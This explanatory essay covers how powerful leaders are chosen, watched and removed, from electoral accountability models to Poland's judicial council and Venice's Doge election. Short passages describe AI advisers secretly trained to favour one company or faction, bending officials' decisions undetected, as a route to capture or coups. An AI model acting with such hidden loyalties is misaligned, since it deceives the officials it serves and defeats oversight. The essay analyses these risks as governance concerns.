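# Choosing, Watching and Removing Powerful Leaders When AI Does Part of Their Work

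## Why concentrated power has to be chosen well and watched

Power is concentrated when one person or a small group has authority over many people and few others can block its use. Heads of government, ministers, heads of large public agencies and, within their firms, chief executives all have this kind of power. Legislators have it jointly, because a narrow majority in a parliament can bind a whole country, though each member alone can do little.

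Societies deliberately create powerful offices because somebody has to command an army or respond to an epidemic before a large assembly could agree on what it wants. *AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes this advantage of the presidency in the traditional American terms "energy" and "unity"; Congress, by contrast, is famously "a 'they' not an 'it'". But one person's poor judgement or bad motives can harm everyone under the office, and few people are in a position to stop it.

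This raises the old questions of how to choose the people who will hold these offices, how to watch them and, if necessary, how to remove them. A newer question is how using AI changes the choosing and the watching, now that it can do the drafting, sorting, forecasting and recommending that used to be the work of a leader's staff.

### Delegation and its two problems

Economists and political scientists treat a powerful office as a case of delegation. One party, the principal, wants something done and hands the task to another party, the agent. Voters are principals and a government is their agent; shareholders are principals and a company's board is theirs. (The word is older than the "AI agents" of the technology press, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.)

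The political scientist James Fearon calls A accountable to B if two conditions hold. There must be an understanding that A has to act in some way on B's behalf, and B must have the power, under formal or informal rules, to reward or punish A for how A does it. Fearon (2012) points out in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* that, on this definition, chief executives are accountable to boards, and boards to stockholders, in the same sense as politicians are to electorates. Neither condition is enough alone. A bank may be able to reward a retiring regulator with a well-paid job, but the regulator isn't accountable to the bank, because nobody thinks the regulator has a duty to act for it. Parents do have a duty to act for their infant, but they aren't accountable to the infant, who can do nothing to punish them.

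Delegation usually runs in a chain. In a parliamentary system, voters elect legislators, the legislators choose or at least tolerate a prime minister, the prime minister picks ministers, and the ministers direct civil servants. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, 2000) analyses the whole system as such a chain. Where voters elect a president directly, the chain is one link shorter. *Executive Performance under Direct and Hierarchical Accountability Structures* (Vlaicu, 2009) compares the two arrangements and notes that appointment by a legislature adds an agency problem between the legislature and the executive. Shareholders are in much the same position as voters in a parliamentary system, since they elect a board, which hires the chief executive. Everyone in the middle of a chain is an agent to those above and a principal to those below, and can fail in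 either role.

Principals face two standard difficulties. One is hidden type, which means that candidates differ in ability and motive and know more about both than anyone else does. Weak or dishonest candidates have good reason to sound like the others. Economists call this problem adverse selection, because the terms of a post can attract the wrong people. For example, an office with wide discretion and little inspection is most valuable to someone who intends to abuse it.

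The other difficulty is hidden action, or moral hazard. Once the agent is in office, the principal either does not see what the agent does or cannot judge it. When a minister awards a contract, the public learns which firm won, but not how carefully the minister read the losing bids or who lobbied the minister in private.

Hidden type and hidden action are hard to tell apart in practice, because the principal mostly sees results. Four years of growth under a finance minister may reflect talent, hard work or a boom in a neighbouring country, and a recession is just as ambiguous. The distinction still matters, because hidden type calls for care before the appointment, while hidden action calls for inspection and incentives after it. An arrangement can handle one problem well and the other poorly. Strøm argues that parliamentary government may be particularly suited to adverse selection, the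 problem of hidden type, but is a less certain cure for moral hazard, the problem of hidden action. Theorists therefore distinguish selection, choosing office-holders for their ability and motives before they act, from sanction, rewarding or punishing them afterwards.

Ordinary jobs have these problems too. A bad hire in an accounts department is also a problem of hidden type, but a supervisor there sees the ledgers and can dismiss the bookkeeper within weeks. A head of government has no such supervisor. The principal is millions of people who see little, want different things and act together only on election day. Fearon adds that courts and other elected officials may also count as principals. A leader with several principals can sometimes satisfy one at another's expense. He may also control much of the information they would use to judge him, because the people who write the reports and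 classify the documents work for him.

### Executive power and representative power

Executive power is the power to decide and command. A president uses it to order troops abroad, and a chief executive uses it to close a factory. Representative power is the power to speak and vote for others. A member of parliament who represents a constituency uses it to vote on the budget, and a company director elected by shareholders uses it to vote on whether to keep the chief executive. Some people hold both kinds, such as a prime minister with a seat in parliament.

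A bad executive does harm by giving a harmful order or failing to give a necessary one. Representatives command nobody and each has only one vote among many, so when one is bad, the harm is usually that the assembly allows something it should have stopped, or that a group of people no longer has anyone to speak for it.

It is also harder to say what a representative owes. The standard starting point is the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains in detail. Pitkin divides the formal side of representation into authorization, the means by which representatives get their position, and accountability, the ability of constituents to punish them. Neither settles how a representative should vote. Delegates follow their constituents' expressed wishes, while trustees follow their own judgement of what is best.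 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would follow his own judgement, and that a representative who gives up his judgement to their opinion betrays them.

This disagreement makes legislators harder to monitor. A legislator who votes against constituents' wishes may be acting properly as a trustee or doing a favour for a donor, and the vote alone doesn't show which.

Some scholars doubt that representation is a principal-agent relation at all. Jane Mansbridge distinguishes four forms of representation, and only one, in which voters judge legislators by their campaign promises, closely resembles the standard principal-agent model. In another, legislators speak for people in other districts, who cannot vote against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from her work that representation can exist without a principal-agent relation. That seems right about the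 concept of representation, but the terms "principal" and "agent" remain useful for narrower questions, such as who may appoint a person and who may dismiss one.

### Three forms of capture

Watching a leader requires institutions, such as a regulator, an auditor, a court or a board. An institution is captured when it serves a leader or an outside interest instead of those it is meant to serve. This can happen in three ways.

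**Capture by outside interests.** The term "capture" comes from the study of regulation, where people have used it loosely. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it more strictly. They call regulation captured when it repeatedly serves the regulated industry at the public's expense, and when that industry intended this and acted to bring it about. A safety rule that happens to suit large firms does not show capture, since the benefit may be a by-product or an accident. Carpenter and Moss concede that so strict a definition will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common at present. They treat industry as the usual source of capture but allow that other groups, such as labour unions, can also capture regulation.

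They also distinguish between weak and strong capture. Under weak capture, the special interest reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing both the policy and the agency.

In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised railroads. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would lean further toward the railroads' view as it aged. Writers have since quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one man, who may have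 had a stake in the matter, predicted it.

Leaders can capture their own overseers, the people or bodies whose task is to watch them, without any outside money. A chief executive who effectively picks the board's directors has reversed the chain of delegation, because the people who should judge him owe him their seats. In the US government, the bodies exposed to this risk include inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies, and the Office of Legal Counsel, whose lawyers advise the executive branch on what the law permits. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility that biased opinions from that office could clear the way for harmful uses of AI. They also ask whether watchdogs can have enough insight into the executive branch while staying independent enough from the president. Overseers elsewhere face the same problem, because they need access that the person they watch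 can often grant or withhold.

**Capture by those who build or run the tools of government.** Officials get much of their information from systems that other people built. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers addressing major global problems, illustrates the danger with an invented story in *Extreme power concentration*. A company called Apex AI supplies the security systems, data analysis and AI advisers for a government council that oversees the country's AI development. All the council's AI systems run on Apex technology and subtly favour Apex, in ways that less advanced models cannot detect. When the president proposes to block a merger that Apex wants, economic models produced for the council forecast collapse and a Chinese lead if he goes ahead, and the proposal fails.

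A secret loyalty is a hidden bias that someone has deliberately trained into an AI system to advance one party's interests. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of research on how small groups might seize power with AI, compares such a system to a human spy, but notes that a whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. Government officials or foreign adversaries might plant a secret loyalty, but the summary regards leaders within AI projects as the greatest risk.

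A company such as Apex is also an outside interest, but it has its own heading because it can influence officials in a different way. A lobbyist has to persuade an official who knows they are being lobbied. The company that makes the official's tools can influence which facts and options the official sees, and the official may never know that the company wanted a particular outcome.

### Restraint through other people's cooperation

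Constitutions and company statutes provide formal checks, such as elections, courts and votes of no confidence. Much of the restraint on leaders is informal, because they rely on other people to do almost everything, and those people can refuse an order, delay it or report it.

O'Keefe and colleagues list reasons why subordinates in the US government might refuse illegal orders. Subordinates' incentives differ from the president's, and they have their own political and moral commitments. The law protects them from losing their jobs for refusing, and a later administration may prosecute them if they obey. O'Keefe and colleagues trace the exposure of the My Lai massacre and of the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison to employees and officers who reported them.

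Size alone has a similar effect. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, recalls in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that civil servants had enormous autonomy, less because of their formal authority than because nobody can in practice govern millions of employees. Prosecutors and police cannot pursue every violation, so they have to choose which ones to pursue, which leaves room for mercy and context. DiNapoli (2026) quotes Rozenshtein's summary that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional". This is surely too strong, since presidents do lose elections and court cases, but anyone who looks for restraint only in legal texts will miss these practical limits.

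Anyone who leads a very large undertaking has to convince many people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run, according to 80,000 Hours.

Informal restraint has a drawback that its defenders sometimes overlook. An official who stalls an unlawful order can just as easily stall a lawful one, including one that a majority voted for. To the leaders at the top, a civil servant who stalls is another agent whose actions are hidden. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people disagree about how much of this friction a government should keep.

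### AI support and AI substitution

AI support means that an AI system advises an office-holder or does the work of staff, while a human keeps the office. For example, a minister might have a system summarise two hundred submissions and draft a decision, then read the draft, change it and sign it. AI substitution means that an AI system makes an office's decisions. An example would be a city handing its licensing commissioner's decisions to a system whose approvals and refusals take effect without anyone's signature.

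Whoever makes the decisions holds the power, and that is not always the person who signs them. In the later years of the Apex story, the council's human members keep their seats, but systems controlled by two companies draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and determine what information reaches the other members. Officially, the systems support the members, but a member who has no other source of facts, and no time to find one, has in effect stopped deciding.

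Using AI to support a leader is not necessarily milder than using it to replace one. If a president replaced most of a department's staff with AI systems, a human would still hold the office, but the people who might have refused, delayed or reported an order would be gone. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that AI systems would by default do none of those things. Rozenshtein describes AI as a possible "cognitive proxy" for the president, which would build one person's preferences into decisions throughout the executive branch.

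Substitution disrupts the chain of delegation at another point, because an AI system replaces the human agent. The system has no career or reputation of its own that a principal could threaten. Its type depends heavily on how its developers trained it, and the public that lives under its decisions may be unable to inspect that training.

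## How performance in office reveals good and bad leaders

Elections can work by sanction or by selection. On the sanction theory, voters dismiss leaders who miss a set standard, so leaders who want to stay work to meet it. On the selection theory, voters treat results as evidence of the leader's hidden type, and keep the leader unless a newcomer would probably do better. One vote can do both jobs, but *A Retrospective Voting Model With Heterogeneous Politicians* (Reed 1994) showed that when politicians differ, voters usually face a trade-off between getting the best performance from current politicians and keeping only the best ones.

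### Setting a standard

Robert Barro began the formal study of elections as a sanction in 1973, and most later writers start from the model in Ferejohn's *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986). The model has one voter, who represents the whole electorate, and an endless supply of identical politicians. In each term, the politician in office learns how favourable conditions are and then decides how hard to work. The voter sees only performance, which is effort multiplied by conditions, so she cannot tell hard work in bad conditions from little work in good ones. She re-elects the politician if performance reaches a cutoff, K.

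The politician never does more than the cutoff requires, because extra work earns nothing. If conditions are θ, an effort of K/θ is just enough, and the politician makes that effort only if

cost of effort K/θ ≤ δ × (value of staying in office − value of losing it),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards. In a bad year the effort needed may cost more than the office is worth, and the politician gives up. A high cutoff therefore gets a lot of work in good times and none in bad times, while a low one gets a little work nearly always.

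A voter can threaten to dismiss a politician who performs badly, but by election day the term is over and dismissal will not improve it. The threat is still credible in Ferejohn's model because the replacement is identical to the incumbent, so the voter loses nothing by carrying it out. That assumption also removes the question of who would govern better, which is what most people think an election is about.

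Ferejohn concluded that the voter should set the same standard in every term. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment that shares the title of Ferejohn's paper, *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found that the derivation mistakenly ignored the effect of later standards on current effort. A politician who expects an easy standard next term has more to lose by being dismissed now, and so works harder. The voter should therefore start strict and become more lenient. In a simple case they solve, conditions are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the burden on the politician rises in proportion to effort, and a dismissed politician never returns. The politician in office then has a 50 percent chance of meeting the standard in the first term, and this chance rises each term toward about 68 percent.

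### Inferring type from results

Fearon doubts that voters mainly use elections in this way. If politicians differ even a little, a voter who looks ahead will choose whichever candidate she expects to govern better, whatever standard she had in mind before. He thinks selection is the better account when voters know they can observe and interpret very little of what politicians do, provided that candidates differ and voters can tell them apart to some extent.

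Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how results help voters to tell candidates apart. Suppose that half of all candidates are good. A good leader delivers good results in a term with probability 0.8 and a bad leader with probability 0.4, because luck also plays a part. After one good term, the chance that the incumbent is good is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67.

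After one bad term it is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

A newcomer is good with probability 0.5, so the re-election rule is to keep the incumbent after a good term and choose the newcomer after a bad one.

Voters who follow this rule make many mistakes. Out of 100 first-term leaders, 50 are good, and voters keep 40 of these and dismiss 10 who were unlucky. They also keep 20 of the 50 bad leaders. Forty newcomers fill the vacancies, and half of them are good. One election therefore raises the number of good leaders from 50 to 60, but it still leaves 40 bad ones in office.

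Odds are easier to work with for longer records. Good leaders have good terms twice as often as bad leaders, so a good term doubles the odds that a leader is good. A bad term cuts the odds to a third of what they were, so it counts for more than a good term in this example. A leader with one good and one bad term has a 0.4 chance of being good, which is lower than a newcomer's.

Results become less useful when voters sometimes mistake a good term for a bad one, or the reverse, even if leaders perform exactly as before. For example, a world recession might hide a leader's contribution.

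| Share of terms that voters misread | Chance that the leader is good after an apparently good term | The same after an apparently bad term | Good leaders per 100 in the next term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.67 | 0.25 | 60 |
| One in ten | 0.64 | 0.31 | 58 |
| One in four | 0.59 | 0.39 | 55 |
| One in two | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 |

The rule stays the same in every row but the last, where results carry no information and voters might as well choose at random. But as results become less clear, voters have less reason to follow the rule if changing leaders has drawbacks. With clear results, a newcomer has a 0.60 chance of a good term, against 0.50 for an incumbent who has just had a bad one. When voters misread a quarter of terms, an incumbent who appears to have had a bad term has about a 0.56 chance of a good one next, and even a small drawback, such as a newcomer's months of inexperience,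 can make it sensible to keep the incumbent.

In general, if p is the share of good candidates, and g and b are the chances that a good and a bad leader appear to succeed, one election raises the share of good leaders by

p × (1 − p) × (g − b).

When p is 0.5 and results are clear, this comes to 0.25 × 0.4, or ten leaders in every hundred. If only one candidate in ten is good, it comes to fewer than four. Even when voters apply the rule perfectly, the outcome depends on who stands for office and how visibly good leaders differ from bad ones.

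### Where sanction and selection conflict

A leader who has two good terms and then a bad one has odds of 2 × 2 × 1/3, or 4 to 3, of being a good leader, which is a probability of 0.57. A voter selecting whoever is more likely to be good keeps this leader, because a newcomer's probability is only 0.5, while a voter enforcing a standard of good results dismisses them. If leaders know that voters are selecting, two good terms give them some freedom to be idle or corrupt in the third.

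When the hope of re-election makes bad leaders try harder, results reveal less about which leaders are good. Suppose that this effort raises bad leaders' chance of good results in their first term from 0.4 to 0.7. Voters benefit at once, because 75 first terms in 100 now go well instead of 60. But a good term now raises the chance that the leader is good only from 0.5 to 0.53, and of the 75 leaders whom voters re-elect, 35 are bad. In their last term, these 35 have no reason to keep trying, because they face no further election. AI support would similarly narrow the gap between good and bad leaders' results if it helped weak leaders more than strong ones. Leaders who work for re-election may also work on the wrong things, because the desire to be re-elected may lead them to pander to public opinion, as Maskin and Tirole point out in *The Politician and the Judge*.

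Reputation can also affect whether voters have reason to prefer an incumbent or a newcomer. *Reputation Effects and Incumbency (Dis)Advantage* (Kartik and Van Weelden, 2018) models politicians whose policy preferences are hidden and who act in office partly to influence what voters believe about them. If newcomers feel this pressure more than established leaders do, voters have a reason, other things being equal, to prefer a newcomer when the pressure improves conduct and the incumbent when it worsens conduct.

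Sanction and selection do not always conflict. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) examines what happens in the long run when good politicians always work and opportunists work only if it benefits them. Dismissing a poor performer then both punishes shirking and tends to remove shirkers. Each voter in the model looks only at the current period, sees performance but not effort, and chooses between the incumbent and a random newcomer.

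The answer depends on whether conditions favour incentives, which they do when politicians find effort easy, performance closely reflects effort and politicians care about the future. Opportunists may then work in every period. But there are also equilibria, stable patterns in which everyone's behaviour makes sense given everyone else's, where opportunists keep returning to office and shirking indefinitely. In these bad patterns, voters sometimes dismiss an incumbent who is more likely than the average politician to be good, because they correctly expect that if he is an opportunist, he is much more likely to shirk than a new opportunist would be. The underlying conditions don't determine whether a good or bad pattern occurs, so a country's political norms may do so.

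When conditions are too poor to keep opportunists working all the time, every equilibrium eventually ends with a good politician who stays in office and always works. Opportunists sooner or later build a record so bad that voters prefer even an unpromising newcomer, while every good politician has some chance of earning a reputation high enough to stay permanently. This result is surprising and somewhat reassuring for countries where discipline is weak, but there is no limit on how long the process may take, and a powerful leader can do lasting damage in one term. It also requires that voters can still dismiss the leader.

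The tension also arises in the design of offices. Braendle and Stutzer (2017), reviewing research on political selection, observe that arrangements that promise better selection of leaders often leave less room to control them afterwards, and vice versa. For example, a long, secure term might attract able people who dislike campaigning, but it gives voters fewer chances to dismiss them.

### Who stands for office

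Voters can choose only among the people who stand for office. Timothy Besley argued in 2005 that his fellow economists had concentrated on politicians' incentives and neglected how honest and competent people come to hold office.

Caselli and Morelli (2004), in *Bad politicians*, explain why such people may be scarce among the candidates. They assume that people who would govern well also tend to earn more in private life, so that an able person gives up more by entering politics. In their model an able person who looks able to voters stands if

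chance of winning × (reward of office − private income) ≥ cost of campaigning.

The reward for holding office includes salary, status and later earnings. Suppose office is worth 3, campaigning costs 0.5 and the chance of winning is 0.8. Someone who could earn 2.5 privately has an expected gain of 0.4 before campaign costs, which is too little to cover them, so they stay out. Someone who could earn only 1 has an expected gain of 1.6 and stands, if they can appear able in a campaign. Dishonest people also have more reason to stand, because theft adds to their reward.

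Voters in the model vote for candidates who appear able. This produces good government when office is rewarding enough. When the reward is too low, able people do not run, so low-ability candidates win even if voters know exactly who is able. Better information about candidates therefore cannot guarantee good government by itself.

Caselli and Morelli add two reasons why the trouble can last. First, bad politicians make office less attractive to good ones, because they lower its prestige, are frustrating to work with and may reduce what politicians can earn after leaving office. Two otherwise identical countries can therefore end up with very different political classes. Second, politicians influence their successors' rewards, and weak ones may keep these low to discourage able rivals. In US state legislatures between 1980 and 1998, nominal salaries changed in only 41 percent of the state-years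 that Caselli and Morelli examined, and 83 percent of the changes came in election years, when the gain would go largely to the next legislature. These figures show that politicians seldom raise their own pay quickly, but not that anyone kept it low to exclude rivals.

Higher pay would help in this model, but it does not sort people by motive in any simple way. Bernheim and Kartik (2010), in *Candidates, Character, and Corruption*, treat public spirit and honesty as separate traits, where honesty means how much a person would suffer from selling out to special interests once in office. Someone may therefore care about the public and still take the money. *Politics, Selection and the Public Interest; Besley's benevolent despot*, a reply to Besley, suggests that it may make sense to select for competence only after solving the problem of motivation, through incentives or selection. This order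 matters most for powerful offices, because a competent leader with bad motives can do more damage than an incompetent one with the same motives.

The best-known evidence on who becomes a politician is more encouraging than the theory. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), by Ernesto Dal Bó and four co-authors, studies Swedish municipal politicians and members of the national parliament. Swedish registers cover the entire population, so the study compares politicians with everyone they represent. For men, the registers include scores from one to nine for cognitive ability and leadership potential, based on tests the army gave at enlistment, at about age 18. For both sexes, the study also uses earnings, adjusted for characteristics such as age and education, as a measure of competence.

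Politicians scored clearly higher than the population on both tests, even after accounting for family background. Their parents' incomes and occupations were still distributed much like those of the population, largely because the politicians from poorer families were especially able. Sweden apparently had competent politicians without giving up social representation.

This is strong evidence that democracies are not bound to attract less able people to office. It is weaker evidence against Caselli and Morelli, whose model allows for good outcomes when office is rewarding enough. Most Swedish municipal politicians serve part-time and keep their ordinary jobs, so they give up much less income than the model's candidates. Swedish parties also draw up the lists of candidates, so the comparison alone cannot separate the parties' influence from the voters'. An enlistment test also does not measure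 honesty, and Sweden has little corruption by international standards.

### How much difference a leader makes

The Bayes example assumed a wide gap between good and bad leaders. Simply comparing growth under different leaders would not measure the real gap, because economic conditions affect who stays in office. Booms help incumbents win elections, and high growth makes coups less likely. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoided this problem by looking at leaders who died in office of illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy.

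Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of the 105 who died in office, they excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because an assassination may be a response to conditions in the country. This left 77 deaths, of which 57 had usable growth figures. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before the year of death with average growth in the five years after it. They tested whether growth changed by more than it normally does in the same countries. They counted changes in either direction, since a successor may be better or worse.

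The changes in growth around leaders' deaths had a variance 31 percent higher than chance would produce. This implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth every year, which over ten years makes an economy about 16 percent larger than it would be under an average leader. As a check, Jones and Olken repeated the analysis as if the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared. The statistical evidence is reasonably good but not overwhelming. A result this strong would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time under one of their two main tests and about 2 percent under the other.

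The effect came from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats, a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by 2.1 percentage points, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The effect was largest in autocracies without political parties, though only nine of the deaths occurred in these, and it disappeared in autocracies with parties. Jones and Olken conclude that leaders matter where institutions are weak. They note that democracy might have prevented Samora Machel's disastrous policies in Mozambique, but might also have constrained Deng Xiaoping's successful ones in China. Concentrated power widens the range of outcomes, which makes it more important to choose leaders well.

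The democratic result does not prove that democratic leaders are interchangeable. With only twenty-two deaths, the test could easily miss a modest effect. It also detects nothing if successive leaders resemble each other, and when a prime minister dies, a colleague from the same party often takes over. Even if the difference between autocracies and democracies is real, its cause is uncertain, because democracies constrain their leaders, choose them differently and remove them more easily, and any of these could explain it. Growth is also only one outcome, and a democratic leader might matter a great deal for civil liberties or the conduct of a war without affecting it.

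Neither this study nor the Swedish one links a leader's qualities to results in office. Dal Bó and co-authors measured politicians' ability but not how well the abler ones governed. Jones and Olken measured changes in growth without establishing whether competence, honesty or ideology caused them. Neither study can show that voters recognise a good leader from the leader's record.

Good leaders must be very hard to recognize, at least from economic growth. In the countries that Jones and Olken studied, annual growth had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If good and bad years follow each other at random, the average over a four-year term still varies by about 3 points, twice the contribution of a leader one standard deviation above average. The noise would take sixteen years to shrink to the size of that contribution. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated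 the contribution of every national leader since 1950 and found that few contributions were statistically distinguishable from zero. As they point out, knowing that leaders matter in general reveals little about any particular one, but voters have to decide whether to keep or dismiss a particular leader.

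## Designing appointments and screening candidates

We can learn little about leaders from their results in office, so choosing them well matters a great deal. Voters directly choose only a few powerful office-holders. Presidents, ministers and boards pick most of the others, and the appointment rules determine who else can influence or block the choice.

### Confirmation, supermajorities, commissions and terms

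Under the most familiar rule, one person or body nominates and another confirms, as when a US president nominates a judge and the Senate votes on the nominee. This guards against a leader filling offices with relatives or obvious incompetents, because somebody outside the leader's circle has to agree in public. The nominator still has more control over the choice, since senators can only accept the nominee or wait for the president to name another. A legislature controlled by the leader's own party may confirm almost anyone.

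A supermajority rule makes the governing party seek votes outside its own ranks. Germany, for example, requires a two-thirds majority to elect judges to its Federal Constitutional Court. In *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, Molinari (2018) calculated how such rules help a minority in an assembly of two factions. If a candidate needs 80 of 100 votes, a faction of 21 can block anyone, so the majority has to bargain with it, but a faction of 20 has no influence. This abrupt change is a weakness because a few members who switch sides can completely alter the result, which makes them worth bribing. Bargaining also requires factions that can tolerate each other. Molinari contrasts Venice with Genoa, a similar maritime republic with stronger clans, which more than once needed an outside authority to restore order. The usual problems in modern legislatures are milder. Seats stay empty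 for months, or the parties take turns naming candidates, which produces a balanced court but not necessarily neutral judges.

Appointment commissions take the search for candidates away from politicians. In England and Wales, a commission has recommended candidates for most judicial posts since 2006, and ministers have only limited power to refuse them. This guards against patronage and weak candidates, but whoever appoints the commissioners may still influence the choice.

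Staggered terms make it harder for one leader to take over a board suddenly. The board of the US Federal Reserve, the central bank, has seven governors with 14-year terms, and one term ends every two years. If nobody leaves early, a president fills two seats in four years and needs a second term to fill a majority. Governors often do leave early, so the change can come faster. If all seven terms ended together, one president could replace the whole board at once. However, staggered terms also make a newly elected government wait for influence that voters may have wanted it to have, and fixed terms protect officials only if the leader cannot dismiss them at will.

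### How capture moved to the appointing body in Poland

Poland's National Council of the Judiciary (KRS) selects candidates for judgeships, and the president then appoints them. The constitution gives the council the task of safeguarding judicial independence, and 15 of its 25 members are judges (Bodnar 2026, *The National Council of the Judiciary in Poland*). Adam Bodnar is a law professor and a former justice minister in the present government. Until 2017, judges elected the 15 judge-members. In December of that year, the governing Law and Justice party (PiS) gave this choice to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. Most of the other seats already belonged to members of parliament and the executive, so politicians now held or filled 23 of the 25. The same law cut short the terms of the sitting judge-members and made the new terms run concurrently, so one majority could replace all 15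 at once.

The constitution requires 15 members of the council that chooses judges to be judges themselves, but it doesn't say who elects them. PiS argued that letting judges elect them made the judiciary a self-perpetuating caste. That is a real accountability problem, but the remedy gave the governing party control over a body meant to keep courts independent of it. Both the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights found that judicial independence was impaired, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Veto* (2026).

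Whoever controls the council controls the list from which every new judge comes, so PiS could change the courts through ordinary turnover without interfering with each one separately. By late 2026, judges appointed after 2017 held as many as 90 percent of the posts in some courts, according to Marek Antas, a judge quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Będą kary i nie ma złudzeń. Co czeka Polskę po wecie prezydenta*. Antas opposes the government's plan to reverse those appointments, so he has a reason to cite the highest figure.

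Prime Minister Donald Tusk's coalition, which replaced PiS in 2023, passed a bill to let judges choose the 15 members again. President Karol Nawrocki, a nationalist whom PiS had supported, vetoed it in February 2026. Free Malaysia Today's *Poland's president vetoes bill restoring courts' independence* (2026) reports his view that the bill was "clearly unconstitutional" and could serve to remove judges the government feared. The coalition lacked the three-fifths majority to override him. Notes from Poland's *Polish parliament pledges to take into account judiciary's picks for council* (2026) describes the coalition's "plan B", in which it kept the PiS rules but passed a resolution promising to take account of judges' wishes.

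Judges around the country then voted confidentially on the candidates, and in May the Sejm elected 15 members, 13 of whom had the judges' support. The other two came from opposition parties because the PiS law requires the list to include a candidate from each parliamentary group, according to Dziennik.pl's *Sejm wybrał nowych członków KRS. PiS zbojkotowało głosowanie*. MEDEL, a European association of judges, says that judges chosen by their peers form a majority of the council for the first time since 2018.

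The vote also showed how weak a supermajority requirement can be. The law requires three-fifths of those who vote. PiS boycotted the session, so only 258 members voted and the threshold fell to 155, which the coalition easily passed with 235 votes. If all 460 members of the Sejm had voted, the threshold would have been 276 and the coalition's 235 votes would have fallen short. Even that would only have delayed the coalition, because the law allows a second vote by absolute majority.

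Plan B relies on the goodwill of whoever holds the majority, because a resolution doesn't bind the next parliament, which could use the same rules to choose 15 loyalists. PiS has the opposite objection, that the arrangement turns the Sejm into a "notary" for the judges' decisions.

The judges already on the bench are a harder problem. In October 2026 the Sejm passed a law to cancel the council's nominations from 2018 to May 2026, declare the posts vacant and hold the competitions again. Nawrocki vetoed this too, at the end of November. According to TVN24's *Karol Nawrocki zawetował ustawę praworządnościową. Waldemar Żurek*, he argued that an ordinary law cannot collectively undo appointments when the constitution guarantees that judges are irremovable. Jacek Tylewicz of the judges' association Themis answered in Rzeczpospolita that the veto means litigants will keep challenging these judges'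 rulings. Both objections are serious, because secure tenure protects an honest judge from a hostile government but also protects a judge selected by a captured council. The effects of capturing an appointing body can therefore outlast the government that captured it.

Both camps still treat appointments as a contest. Nawrocki has refused 46 judicial nominations and promised to block judges who question the status of colleagues appointed under the disputed rules, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. On the government's side, a close ally of Tusk was elected to the constitutional court in September, according to Notes from Poland's *Prime minister's "right-hand man" elected as Polish constitutional court judge* (2026).

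### The election of the Doge of Venice

Anyone who wants to capture an appointing body has to know who will sit on it. The Republic of Venice made this impossible to predict by alternating lotteries with votes. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, it used ten such rounds to elect its head of state, the Doge, for life. The electorate was the Great Council, an assembly of male oligarchs that grew from about 480 members in 1268 to more than 2,000.

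| Round | What happened | Size of the resulting group | Approvals needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Lottery among council members aged 30 or over | 30 | – |
| 2 | Lottery among the 30 | 9 | – |
| 3 | The 9 elected a new group | 40 | 7 of 9 for each member |
| 4 | Lottery among the 40 | 12 | – |
| 5 | The 12 elected a new group | 25 | 9 of 12 for each member |
| 6 | Lottery among the 25 | 9 | – |
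| 7 | The 9 elected a new group | 45 | 7 of 9 for each member |
| 8 | Lottery among the 45 | 11 | – |
| 9 | The 11 elected the final electors | 41 | 9 of 11 for each member |
| 10 | The 41 elected the Doge | 1 | 25 of 41 |

The Venetians allowed no family to have two members in the same group. Until the last round, each vote required three-quarters approval, rounded up. The second of the two lotteries at the start was useful because they drew balls from an urn, and 30 balls are much easier to mix properly than 480.

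The computer scientists Mowbray and Gollmann analysed these rules in *Electing the Doge of Venice* (2007) because networks of computers that don't trust each other sometimes have to elect a leader too. They assume two factions, each loyal to one candidate, whose members never change sides and vote for each other whenever they can. Under simple majority voting, the larger faction would always win. The Venetian rules still favour the larger faction but give the smaller one a chance. According to their formulas, a faction with 20 percent of a large electorate has a 7 percent chance of choosing the Doge, one with 30 percent has a 19 percent chance, and one with 40 percent has a 33 percent chance.

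Much of this depended on the nine men drawn in the second round. If one faction had at least seven of them, it could fill every later group with its own people and was certain to win. Otherwise the two factions had to negotiate, and either could hold up the election indefinitely. With 480 voters, negotiation was more likely than not once the smaller faction had 138 supporters, about 29 percent. So even a faction that lost the Dogeship could often get concessions.

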